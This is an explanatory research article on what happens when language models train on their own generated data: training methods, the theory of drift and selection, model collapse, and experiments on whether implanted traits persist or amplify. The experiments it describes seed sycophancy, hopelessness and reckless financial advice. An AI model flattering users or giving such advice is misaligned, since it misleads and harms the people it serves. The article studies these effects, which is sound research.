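# Amplification of unintended traits when models train on their own generated data

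## What does it mean for a model to train on its own output?

Self-training means training a language model on text that the same model, or an earlier version of it, generated. Developers do this because human-written examples are slow and expensive to collect, while a good model can write millions of usable ones. But the generated examples also reflect traits of the model that the developers didn't intend to pass on. For example, a model that tends to flatter its users will write flattering answers, and a successor trained on them may learn to flatter along with the intended skill. Experiments are needed to determine whether the tendency then grows, stays the same or fades over further rounds, and the result depends heavily on how the developers set up those rounds.

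In the simplest arrangement, a developer puts 3,000 questions to a model, perhaps requests for advice about work and health, and trains the model to reproduce its own answers. The developer then puts the same questions to the resulting model, which differs slightly from the first, and uses its answers as the next training set. Each round of producing answers and training on them is called a generation. Humans write only the questions, so any change in the answers must come from the process itself. Suppose 400 of the first 3,000 answers open with needless praise. Counting such openings in the second model's answers, and later in the fifth's, shows whether the habit is growing.

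### How training changes a model

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first set the weights by pretraining, which means training the model to predict the next token over trillions of tokens, many of them from the web. They then turn the model into an assistant through post-training.

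Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with example responses, adjusting its weights to make each token of each response more probable. Nothing in the procedure marks a response as bad. If about one example in seven opens with praise, the model learns to open with praise roughly that often.

In preference optimisation, the developer supplies a chosen and a rejected response for each prompt, and training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO measures this change against a frozen reference copy of the model, and a setting called β controls how heavily it penalises drift from that copy. Because the training signal is the difference between the two responses, training reinforces any trait that is slightly more common among the chosen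 ones, whether or not anyone chose them for it.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses instead of being given examples. Each response receives a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu et al., 2026) describes a widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's weight in training is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, suppose the model writes 16 answers to a maths problem and 4 are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Because the model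 trains only on text it has just written, reinforcement learning is also a form of self-training, and outside information can enter only through the score.

Any of these techniques can update all the weights or only a small add-on. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues published in 2021, freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to a large weight matrix as a correction. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-16 correction has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. The saving matters here because experiments over many generations train many models in succession.

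### How model text gets back into training

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a loop that runs without ongoing human annotation and in which each round reuses the outputs of earlier ones. The loop can include outside teachers, verifiers and reward models. Published industrial pipelines tend not to fully meet this definition, because people step in between rounds to look for weaknesses and change the data. But they contain all the parts of such a loop, several of which go back to methods from 2022.

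One way to train a model on its own output is to have it write its own exercises. In Self-Instruct (2022), Wang and colleagues started from 175 human-written tasks, showed GPT-3 a few at a time, and asked it for new tasks and then for answers to them. They threw out near-duplicates, added the rest to the pool, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the result. Current pipelines do the same on a larger scale, often using another developer's model to generate the data. For one dataset described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the technical report for a 550-billion-parameter model, NVIDIA researchers extracted factual statements from Wikipedia articles and had one of Alibaba's Qwen models write a question about each. Adding these questions to the last 100 billion tokens of a smaller model's pretraining raised its accuracy on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, from 40% to 50%.

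A second route keeps only the answers that pass a check. In STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022, a model writes out its reasoning on problems with known answers. If the final answer is right, the reasoning goes into the training set. If it is wrong, the model tries again with the correct answer as a hint. The developer then fine-tunes on the successes and repeats the process. Generating many candidates and discarding the failures is called rejection sampling. NVIDIA used it for programs that run on graphics chips. Its pipeline compiled each candidate, tested its numerical results, timed it, and kept the fastest of the correct ones. For mathematics, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote solutions to 95,164 problems, and a separate model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, compared them with reference answers, leaving about 545,000 that passed.

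A check on the final answer does not examine the rest of the text, so two correct solutions can both pass even if they differ in tone, in how certain they sound and in how they treat the reader. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports a similar problem in software tasks, where many recordings of a model at work reached the goal but contained habits that NVIDIA did not want to teach. The developers wrote rules to exclude such recordings, for example those in which the model edited code and never ran the tests, but these rules catch only the habits that someone thought to list.

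Feedback can also come from a model. In Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022, a model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. The developers then fine-tune the model on the rewrites. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its judgments provide the reward for reinforcement learning. *Claude's new constitution*, a post by Anthropic, suggests that the company still works this way. Claude uses the constitution to write conversations and responses and to rank possible responses, all of which Anthropic can use to train future versions of Claude. Few public statements by developers come this close to describing a closed loop within one family of models.

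Preference pairs are a related case. The developer samples two or more answers to a prompt from the current model, a human or automated grader picks the better one, and the developer uses the pair for DPO or to train a reward model. In the Nemotron pipeline, the grader for chat is a language model that compares two candidate responses. NVIDIA built it from an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) of the model it would grade.

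Distillation trains a student on the output of a teacher, normally a stronger or more specialised model. In the simplest form, the teacher writes responses and the student is trained on them with SFT. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) classifies 51% of its 5.27 million SFT examples as mathematics and code distillation, with models from Alibaba and DeepSeek as the teachers. During 2026 several developers added on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher only grades it, token by token. The training signal for each token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for it minus the logarithm of the student's. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the signal is −1.6, and training makes the student less likely to produce that token.

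The teachers in on-policy distillation are often closely related to the student. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a generalist model that its developers trained further into twelve specialists, in areas such as coding and office work, and then combined into a single released model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports more than ten teachers and one student. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model meant to run on users' own devices, trained with on-policy distillation between SFT and reinforcement learning. Shared ancestry between teacher and student is relevant to subliminal learning, the transfer of a trait through data whose content has nothing to do with the trait.

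### Model-written text on the web

The last route needs no decision by anyone. People publish text that models wrote, crawlers collect it, and it ends up in the next pretraining corpus. Two independent measurements put the AI share of newly published web material at roughly a third. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, ran a detector on a sample of English pages from the Internet Archive. By mid-2025 it classed about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from none before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. In a July 2026 snapshot from a different archive, Common Crawl, Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* found signs of AI authorship on 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, as Pew notes, so the dated ones may not be typical. The share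 is higher for articles alone. The marketing firm Graphite put it at about half of new English-language articles and lists since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

A crawler collects old pages as well as new ones, so AI-generated text makes up a smaller share of a whole snapshot than of new pages. Estimates of that smaller share disagree. Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on 10% of all English pages in July 2026. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated about 24% of pages in all languages a month later, with the share rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. The gap is probably due to method. Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detectors' errors in both directions and left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, whereas Pew reported the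 share that one detector flagged. Language can't explain the gap, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages. A developer who filters for quality will also get a different share from either estimate, since Visokay and colleagues estimated 11.6% for pages on the most heavily linked domains and 27.5% for those on the least linked.

Developers also put model-written text into pretraining on purpose, in much larger amounts than enter by accident. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a mix of 20 trillion tokens, of which more than 8 trillion are synthetic, including about 6.5 trillion tokens of existing web text that models rephrased. *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's system card (a developer's public account of a model) for a 2026 release, lists synthetic data from other models among the training sources. Dolezal and colleagues expect the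 spread of AI text online to affect pretraining but leave post-training largely untouched, because post-training mostly uses freshly generated data. That seems right about contamination from the web, but post-training could still pass on traits, because the freshly generated data also comes from models.

### Four choices that define a loop

These pipelines are all messier than the loop of 3,000 questions. Several models contribute text, people intervene between rounds, and a trait can come from a teacher model at another company. Researchers have to simplify to measure anything, and doing so involves four design choices. Two experiments can both be called tests of self-training and differ on all four.

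The first is where each generation's weights start. In restarted training, the developer trains a fresh copy of the base model, the one the loop began with, on the latest data. Generation five can then inherit what generation four learned only through the text generation four generated. In continued training, generation five starts from generation four's weights, so changes accumulate, including changes that never showed in the text. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) uses both methods. Its SFT loop restarts from the initial model every time, while its main DPO loop continues from the previous checkpoint.

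Both kinds occur in practice. STaR restarts from the original model in every round. *Motif 3* (2026) trained a preliminary model, used it to find the decisions at which failed attempts went wrong, and then trained the final student from the pretrained checkpoint. NVIDIA instead kept training the same student. After a first round of on-policy distillation, it trained new specialist teachers from the updated student, then distilled them and some of the first-round teachers back into the student.

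The second choice is whether each generation's text replaces the earlier text or is added to it. Suppose the developer in the opening example also has 3,000 human-written answers. If every new batch replaces everything before it, the second generation trains on no human text. If the batches accumulate, the training set after five rounds of writing holds 18,000 answers, with one sixth written by humans and one sixth by the newest model. Roe and colleagues replace the data each time, which is a harsher test than most real pipelines would pose. Accumulating data is also a standard defence against model collapse, in which models repeatedly trained on generated data lose diversity and rare content.

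When training data accumulates, old text stays in use, along with any traits it carries. NVIDIA reused about 45,000 safety examples, with model-written responses, from the training of an earlier model, Nemotron 3 Super. It had them translated into six languages, filtered the translations, and added about 15,000 examples in each language. Any mannerism in the original responses that survived translation now appears in a set three times the size of the original.

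Third, the developer may train on everything the model wrote or only on a selection. Without selection, traits such as flattery appear in the training set as often as they do in the model's output. Selection can change that rate before training starts. If 20% of answers flatter the user, and a grader keeps 60% of those and 40% of the others, flattering answers make up about 27% of what remains. A filter that tests only whether a sum is right may leave the rate unchanged if flattery is unrelated to getting the sum right. It is hard to know in advance which of these a real filter will resemble, because few developers measure traits that their filters do not target.

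The last choice is what does the grading, and it arises wherever outputs are selected or rewarded. A compiler or a list of known answers is independent of the model, so it will reject a wrong program however confidently the model presents it. At the other extreme, the model grades itself, either by scoring its own answers or by treating its most frequent answer as correct. Yang and colleagues order reward sources by how much they rely on independent evidence, and warn that feedback becomes more open to miscalibration and correlated errors as that reliance decreases.

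Some large-scale training now uses the model itself as the grader. For tasks with no simple check, *DeepSeek-V4* drops the separate reward model and has the network that writes the responses also judge them, using written rubrics and a small amount of human annotation. NVIDIA's chat grader is an intermediate case. It is a separately trained model, but it started from the same weights as the model it grades and could share some of its preferences.

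### Trait, transfer, persistence and amplification

A trait is a behavioural tendency that researchers can score across many prompts, such as sycophancy or a liking for owls. Another language model usually does the scoring. Roe and colleagues asked each model generation 12 questions per trait and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate every response from 1 to 100 for how strongly it showed the trait, and separately for how coherent it was. Differences of a few points mean little because 12 questions is a small sample and model judges are noisy.

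Transfer means that a trait passes, at any strength, from the model that wrote the data to the model that trained on it. One round of training is enough to show it. Persistence means that the trait stays at roughly the same strength over generations, and amplification means that later generations score higher than the model that started the loop. The invented scores below, out of 100, illustrate the differences. In every run, the untreated base model scores 10, and the first teacher, a copy of the base that researchers deliberately gave the trait, scores 60.

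| Run | First teacher | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 3 | Gen. 4 | Gen. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 60 | 11 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Transfer, then decay | 60 | 45 | 33 | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| Weaker transfer, then persistence | 60 | 35 | 36 | 34 | 35 | 36 |
| Persistence at full strength | 60 | 58 | 61 | 59 | 62 | 60 |
| Brief rise | 60 | 78 | 67 | 61 | 58 | 60 |
| Amplification | 60 | 64 | 69 | 74 | 79 | 85 |

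An experiment that stopped after one generation would show transfer in five of the six runs, but not what happened in later generations. The run with only a brief rise would also rank above the run that really amplifies the trait. At the fifth generation, the run with weaker transfer still scores 26 points above the base model, which might look like growth to someone who compared it only with the base model, but its score is lower than the first teacher's.

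Roe and colleagues measure amplification by the difference Δ<sub>*j*</sub> = *s*(*M*<sub>*j*</sub>) − *s*(*M*<sub>seed</sub>), where *s*(*M*) is a model's trait score, *M*<sub>*j*</sub> is the model at generation *j*, and *M*<sub>seed</sub> is the model that received the trait at the start. They count a run as amplification if Δ<sub>*j*</sub> reaches 15 at the fourth generation or later. Only the last run in the table qualifies, with a difference of 19 at generation four. Waiting until the fourth generation excludes brief rises, and the 15-point threshold excludes differences small enough to be noise in the judge's scores.

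The rule produces some odd results. A trait that rose 10 points and stayed there would not count, nor could any trait that began above 85, because the scale stops at 100. A run that jumped at generation four and then collapsed would count. The choice of starting model also matters. When researchers implant a trait, as here, they compare later generations with the seeded model. When they study a tendency the model already has, such as overconfidence, the base model generates the first batch of data, and its score is the baseline.

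## Why would repeated self-training strengthen a trait?

When a model trains on its own output, its flattering answers make flattery more probable, but its plain answers also make plain answers more probable. If the training set is a fair sample of what the model writes, the two effects cancel on average, so a trait can grow only through some further cause. The main candidates are chance, the model's prior leanings, distortions in how developers sample or fit the text, and selection among the outputs.

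### The neutral case

Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that a model gives answer *y*. SFT moves the weights in the direction that most increases log *p*(*y*) for each training answer. This direction is the gradient, written ∇log *p*(*y*), and it equals ∇*p*(*y*)/*p*(*y*). When the model itself writes the answers, each *y* turns up with probability *p*(*y*), so the average direction is

Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *p*(*y*) ∇log *p*(*y*) = Σ<sub>*y*</sub> ∇*p*(*y*) = ∇ Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *p*(*y*) = ∇1 = 0.

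The last steps hold because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1 whatever the weights are. Suppose a model flatters in 10% of its answers and training can adjust only the log-odds of flattery. Each flattering answer pushes the log-odds up by 0.9 units, and each plain answer pushes them down by 0.1. In 100 typical answers, the ten flattering ones push the log-odds up by 9 units in total and the ninety plain ones push them down by 9, so the net change is zero.

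Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, use this argument to show that self-training doesn't have to make a model more confident. They point out that the argument covers only the expected update. Finite samples, the optimiser and LoRA all add noise, so the model will still change, but not in any systematic direction.

The argument applies directly to continued training, where the model being updated also wrote the data. In restarted training, a fresh base model (the student) learns from text that a different model (the teacher) wrote, and the gradient pulls the student towards the teacher. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) proves that a learner that fully minimises the usual next-token loss ends up with the distribution that produced the text, or with the closest one it can represent. A complete fit would therefore copy the trait at its existing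 strength without strengthening it. A partial fit would leave the student somewhere between the base and the teacher, so an implanted trait would fade over several rounds.

### Chance

A training set is a finite sample, so the share of answers with a trait will differ slightly from the model's true rate. If the true rate is *p* and the developer draws *N* independent answers, the standard deviation of the share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). At *p* = 0.5, this is about 0.09 for 30 answers and 0.016 for 1,000. If a student model copies the share exactly, that share becomes its true rate, and the next sample adds a new error. After ten rounds, the standard deviation of the rate is about 0.27 with 30 answers per round and 0.05 with 1,000.

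A trait can spread by chance alone, which population geneticists call genetic drift. They usually describe drift with the Wright-Fisher model, in which each generation is a random sample of the one before. Riis shows that a language model reduced to a table of word frequencies exactly follows this model when it repeatedly retrains on its own text. A word's expected frequency never changes, but random errors accumulate until one variant has displaced the others. Each copy present at the start is equally likely to be the ancestor of the whole final population, so a trait's chance of taking over equals its starting share (*Population genetics*, 2024). If 400 of 3,000 answers open with needless praise, drift alone would give the habit a 13% chance of becoming universal and an 87% chance of dying out.

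*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) defines diversity as the probability that two randomly drawn items differ. Drift multiplies this diversity by 1 − 1/*n* on average each generation, where *n* is the sample size. With 30 samples, diversity halves after about 20 generations. With 3,000, it takes about 2,080 generations, far longer than any loop that developers run. After ten rounds of 3,000 answers, drift would change the frequency of the praise habit with a standard deviation of only about two percentage points.

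Chance is a poor explanation for a large rise in a trait when the loop uses thousands of answers, though it can easily produce one in a small experiment. Repeating the run with different random seeds is a good check. Random drift doesn't consistently push a trait up or down, so the trait is unlikely to rise in all of several runs by luck.

Rare traits are more likely to disappear by chance. A trait found in a fraction *p* of answers has a (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup> chance of being absent from a sample of *N* answers, so a behaviour found in one answer in 10,000 has a 74% chance of being absent from a batch of 3,000. In Riis's simplest models, which give zero probability to anything unseen, a form that disappears never returns if each round's data fully replaces the last. Neural networks behave somewhat differently. Gilestro found that two small sequence generators gave some probability to items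 they had never seen, and so lost diversity more slowly than drift predicts. An image generator, however, concentrated on its most common outputs and lost diversity faster.

### The learner's prior

Self-training resembles iterated learning, a process cognitive scientists have long studied, in which a person learns a language from someone's utterances and then produces utterances for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out what happens when every learner follows Bayes' rule. All learners start with the same prior, which assigns a probability to every hypothesis about where the data came from. Each learner multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how probable that hypothesis makes the observed data, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior. The learner then adopts one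 hypothesis and uses it to produce data for the next learner.

The outcome depends on how learners choose from the posterior. If they sample from it, taking a hypothesis with 70% posterior probability 70% of the time, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis converges over generations to its prior probability, regardless of what the first learner believed. The amount of data passed between learners affects only how fast this happens. The first learner's influence fades because every later learner applies the same prior again.

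If learners instead adopt whichever hypothesis has the highest posterior probability, the chain can exaggerate the prior. Griffiths and Kalish illustrate the difference with two languages. Each learner sees one object and observes whether the speaker names it. Suppose the languages agree on half of the objects, speakers make errors 5% of the time, and the prior gives the first language a probability of 60%. In a chain that starts with a speaker of the second language, learners who sample from the posterior have a 36% chance of speaking the first language after one generation and 56% after three, and the chance settles at 60%. For learners who always choose the more probable language, it settles at 95%.

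The extra 35 points come from observations that can't distinguish the languages. Given one of these, a sampling learner picks the first language 60% of the time, and a maximising learner picks it every time. Any prior between 50% and 95% in favour of the first language leads to the same 95%, so a very slight leaning can have the same effect as a strong one. If the languages never agreed, a leaning in that range would have no effect, and maximising learners would settle at 50%. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) also shows that a slight, steady increase in the length of the training sessions is enough to keep a chain from forgetting what the first learner knew.

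Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) apply this theory to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. They prove that when maximising learners share a prior, repeated learning concentrates belief on a peak of that prior. If something between rounds rules out certain hypotheses, belief concentrates on a peak among those that remain. The chain is erratic when each round has very few examples. With very many, the data outweigh the prior and each learner nearly copies its predecessor, so belief moves towards the peak slowly. The result therefore predicts the direction of change, but not whether amplification will be visible within five or ten rounds.

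Most of their experiments used in-context learning, in which a model reads examples in its prompt and its weights stay fixed. In one, models inferred which objects switch on a light, then produced examples for the next round. The researchers introduced a bias by naming one object "screen" and telling the model to turn the screen off after the experiment. Over the rounds, the models became more confident that the screen did not switch on the light. When the examples provided only weak evidence about the answer, this confidence approached certainty at five of the six bias strengths tested.

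In another experiment, models invented acronyms from earlier examples, and the researchers counted how many were common words. The share rose from 20% (4 of 20) to about 94%. When a filter passed on only the uncommon words, the share ended at 25%.

Ren and colleagues also trained the weights of Meta's Llama-2-7B with several rounds of DPO in which another language model chose the more helpful response. The responses kept getting longer. Asking the grader to prefer concise answers slowed this growth, which suggests that much of it came from the grader's preference for longer responses. The experiment is therefore better evidence for selection than for the effect of a prior.

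Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used similar chains to measure what GPT-4 assumes about everyday quantities and causes. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task, and the chains settled within 1 to 11 steps. In a coin-flipping task, GPT-4 saw ten flips and estimated the chance of heads, and that estimate was used to generate the next ten flips. The estimates moved towards 0 or 1, as they do in human chains. But with only ten flips per step, a learner that simply repeated the observed frequency would also drift to the extremes, so this task alone can't distinguish the effect of a prior from chance.

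When each round restarts from the base model, the prior is roughly that model's behaviour plus whatever is easy to learn under its training procedure. The theory then predicts that an implanted trait will fade towards the base model's own level, and that only leanings the base model already has can be exaggerated. In continued training, the learners no longer share a prior, because each starts from weights that the last round changed.

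Language models meet the other assumptions only loosely. Zhu and Griffiths describe neural networks as still far from ideal Bayesian learners, and Ren and colleagues note that developers usually stop fine-tuning before a model has fully learned its data. A language model can also learn how often to flatter, not just whether to, and thousands of examples will fix that rate quite precisely. The prior probably matters most where the training data don't determine the behaviour, such as on prompts unlike any in the training set.

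### Distorted sampling and fitting

The zero-gradient argument requires exact samples, and developers rarely use them. They often lower the temperature, a setting that raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales. They also use top-*p* sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.95. Both favour outputs that were already likely.

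The effect compounds if the next model learns the distorted distribution. Suppose a single token decides whether an answer sounds certain, and the model picks the certain version 60% of the time. Sampling at a temperature of 0.8 raises that to 62% in the first round of data. After ten rounds it reaches 98%, if each model copies its data perfectly. If the certain version had started at 10%, it would fall to 6% after one round and soon vanish. This distortion amplifies majority behaviour at the expense of minority behaviour, whatever the content.

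However, a trait's average rate is not enough to predict how sharpening will change it. A model that flatters in 13% of its answers might flatter almost always when users share poems and almost never when they ask about tax. Sharpening would make flattery nearly universal for poems and eliminate it for tax, so the overall rate could rise, fall or barely change.

Training several times on the same answers can also strengthen a trait on individual prompts. If a prompt has only one sampled answer, the best fit puts all the probability on that answer, and each extra pass over the data moves the model closer to that fit. This is drift with a sample size of one for each prompt. The trait's average rate across prompts may stay the same while the model's behavior on each prompt becomes much more predictable. Sumit and colleagues traced a steady sharpening in their loop to repeated fitting and top-*p*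 sampling. In a single run without either, the spread of the model's output stayed flat.

Sampling can also narrow text without any training. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, had models repeatedly rephrase or translate their own previous output. Some chains settled into a small set of recurring sentences, while others kept producing new ones. Diversity could rise or fall depending on the temperature and the starting sentence.

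### Selection

Selection can push a trait up whether it is common or rare. Suppose that training looks for a new distribution *p* with a high average reward *r*(*y*), but charges a penalty for moving away from the old one. The penalty is β times the average of log(*p*(*y*)/*p*<sub>old</sub>(*y*)) over the new model's answers. DPO is derived from this objective, and many forms of reinforcement learning use it. At the best *p*, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so *r*(*y*) − β log(*p*(*y*)/*p*<sub>old</sub>(*y*)) must have the same value for every answer. Rearranging gives

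*p*<sub>new</sub>(*y*) ∝ *p*<sub>old</sub>(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β).

If answers with a trait earn *d* more reward than answers without it, each round multiplies the odds of the trait by exp(*d*/β). When β is small, a small preference can have a large effect. Filtering also multiplies the odds. The grader described earlier kept 60% of the flattering answers and 40% of the others, which multiplied the odds of flattery by 1.5.

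If a trait begins at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and a preference multiplies the odds by 1.5, one round brings the trait to 14.3%. In continued training, each round starts from the previous round's result, so after ten rounds the odds have grown 57.7-fold and the trait is at 86.5%. If the developer instead returns to the base model each round and applies the same preference to the base model's own distribution, the trait is at 14.3% after every round.

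Restarting the weights doesn't always give this protection. If each round filters the latest model's answers and trains a fresh copy of the base model to reproduce them, the gains can accumulate in the text. The outcome depends on how completely the fresh model fits the data. The last row of the table assumes that the fresh model closes 80% of the gap, in log-odds, between the base and the filtered answers.

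| Loop | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued training | 10% | 14.3% | 20.0% | 45.8% | 86.5% |
| Restarted, preference applied to the base | 10% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Restarted, fitting 80% of the way to the filtered text | 10% | 13.3% | 16.6% | 24.8% | 32.1% |

The third loop levels off at 36%, but it would match the first with a perfect fit. Incomplete learning therefore limits amplification in a restarted loop, which is consistent with Roe and colleagues' conclusion that amplification appears to require continual learning. The grader's preference is fixed in all three loops, but a real grader's preference may weaken once most answers show the trait, or grow if the grader is also changing.

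Selection can also happen after a model generates text, when people and ranking systems choose what to publish and promote. Riis models this with simple next-word predictors that read from and write to a shared body of text. When they publish everything they generate, the text converges to a state in which looking further ahead gives no advantage. When publication favours quality or correctness, deeper structure survives. In an example using Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, a filter that favoured text the model could continue without losing its context kept more of the model's longer contexts in use, but the text became more repetitive.

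### Model collapse and rare content

Researchers first observed these effects as model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found that indiscriminate training on generated data causes this loss of rare content in language models and two other kinds of generative model. Gilestro reports that a generator of handwritten digit images, trained only on its own output, went from thirty distinct kinds of image to one within fifteen generations. Both random drift from finite sampling and a preference for likely outputs contribute to collapse.

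Collapse removes rare content, so it can erase a rare trait or strengthen a common one. If a model admits doubt in 5% of its answers, collapse may remove those admissions. Whether a researcher then sees a trait fade or grow depends on whether they score "expresses doubt" or "sounds certain." Traits can also grow without collapse. In Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification*, GPT-2 became more politically skewed with each training cycle even when the researchers kept collapse under control.

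Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested whether iterated learning predicts the order in which content disappears. They trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B for ten restarted generations, with 50,000 generated passages per round and five random seeds per condition. As they predicted, rare constructions declined most. By the tenth generation of LLaMA-2, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, while purely grammatical patterns lasted 8.7. Irregular English verb forms declined by 43%, starting with the less common ones. For example, "wringed" replaced "wrung".

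Ordinary collapse should only reduce how systematically sentence form tracks meaning. Under iterated learning, this should first rise, because regular patterns are easier to learn, and then fall if nothing rewards successful communication. The score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. The same rise and fall appeared when the starting text was artificially regular, so the early rise wasn't simply due to the removal of messy examples.

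Keeping a random 70% of the passages made no real difference, and the final score was 0.33. Keeping the 70% that a larger model rated highest for usable content held the final score at 0.48. Irregular verbs still declined by 15% under that filter, so selecting for one property only partly protected another.

These results fit the theory well, but they don't isolate the prior's effect. Guo and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8 with top-*p* at 0.95 and trained for three passes over each batch, all of which favour likely outputs even without a prior. Lowering the temperature made the peak come earlier, as their theory predicts for a tighter bottleneck, but distorted sampling would plausibly do the same. Another of their confirmed predictions is harder to interpret. The exponent describing how quickly word frequency falls with rank dropped from 1.07 to 0.82. They interpret this as narrowing,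 but on its face a lower exponent means that word use is spread more evenly. All their measures concern linguistic structure, so they are only indirect evidence about traits such as sycophancy.

### When a model's errors return as data

*Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) uses a learning-theory game to study whether a model's own mistakes can mislead it permanently. An adversary secretly picks a language, meaning a set of valid strings, from a known collection and reveals examples one at a time. The generator must eventually produce only valid strings that it hasn't yet seen. In the replay version, the adversary may also insert anything the generator has previously produced, including its errors, without marking it as generated.

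Whether replay does harm depends on how strong a guarantee is required. If one fixed number of distinct examples is enough for every language in the collection, the same number is enough with replay. If the number may differ between languages, replay can make a solvable problem impossible. If the generator only has to succeed eventually, with no limit set in advance, replay does not prevent this when the languages can be put in a numbered list, but it does for some larger collections. Replay does the most damage when the generator must choose an entire language from the collection instead of producing one string at a time. It can then cause failure even when the collection contains only finitely many languages.

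These are worst-case results about whether output is valid, so they don't give the rate of any trait. They show that a model need not get locked into errors that are fed back to it, at least if the generator can adapt its strategy. Ignoring every example that matches the generator's own earlier output may not be enough, because an adversary could make almost every example a replay, and the generator would then learn nothing new. For the strongest guarantee, Racca and colleagues solve this by restricting what the generator may output until it has seen enough examples that it can trust.

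## Do traits grow or fade over generations?

When models copy their predecessors' answers, implanted traits mostly fade or hold steady. The broadest evidence comes from Roe and colleagues, who scored more than 1,000 models. They call the process "mostly idempotent", meaning that repeating it mostly has no further effect. The exceptions are more important than this general result, because one kind of loop made traits grow in nearly every setting.

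### Copying an implanted trait

The team implanted seven traits, one at a time: sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, misalignment, pessimism about the chipmaker NVIDIA's shares, "lucky" (superstitious optimism) and "bliss" (a mystical, gushing tone). For misalignment, they used an existing set of reckless financial advice. One example is advice to a user to put an entire work bonus into a single technology start-up.

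In the SFT runs, training on a few dozen examples or fewer often turned the initial model into a seed model with the trait. The seed model then answered open-ended questions about personal dilemmas, and a fresh copy of the initial model trained on those answers. The main runs used Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The researchers varied the number of seed examples and the number of answers that each generation passed to the next.

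Adding a few seed examples could raise the seed model's score sharply, so the number had to be chosen carefully. For each model and trait, the team searched for the smallest number that pushed the score past each of 5, 20, 40, 60 and 80 points out of 100. In the hopelessness runs that the team later repeated, 14 examples pushed the score past 5, 16 pushed it past 40, and 18 pushed it past 80.

With only a few dozen answers per generation, the results were erratic. The lucky trait amplified, which the team defined as a 15-point rise at the fourth generation or later, when the seed model had learned from 24 examples, but it fell to near zero by the sixth generation when the seed model had learned from 26. Hopelessness reached scores between 83 and 99 in some runs and dropped back to the initial model's 2 to 5 points in neighbouring ones. Larger samples made the results steadier. With 250 or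 1,000 answers per generation, bliss stayed roughly level, and with enough seed examples it lasted at least 20 generations without growing. Hidden traits seem to weaken more at first. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), they lost 42% to 47% of their expression in the first step and declined slowly after that.

The contrast between 24 and 26 examples is probably due to chance, though it looks like a threshold. Roe and colleagues repeated runs that had amplified a trait, using the same settings and new random seeds. They kept the original seed model in some repeats and trained a new one in others.

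| Trait and setup | Amplified with seed model kept | Amplified with seed model retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness, restarted training | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continued training | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Bliss, constant learning rate | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Bliss, falling learning rate | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| NVIDIA pessimism | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
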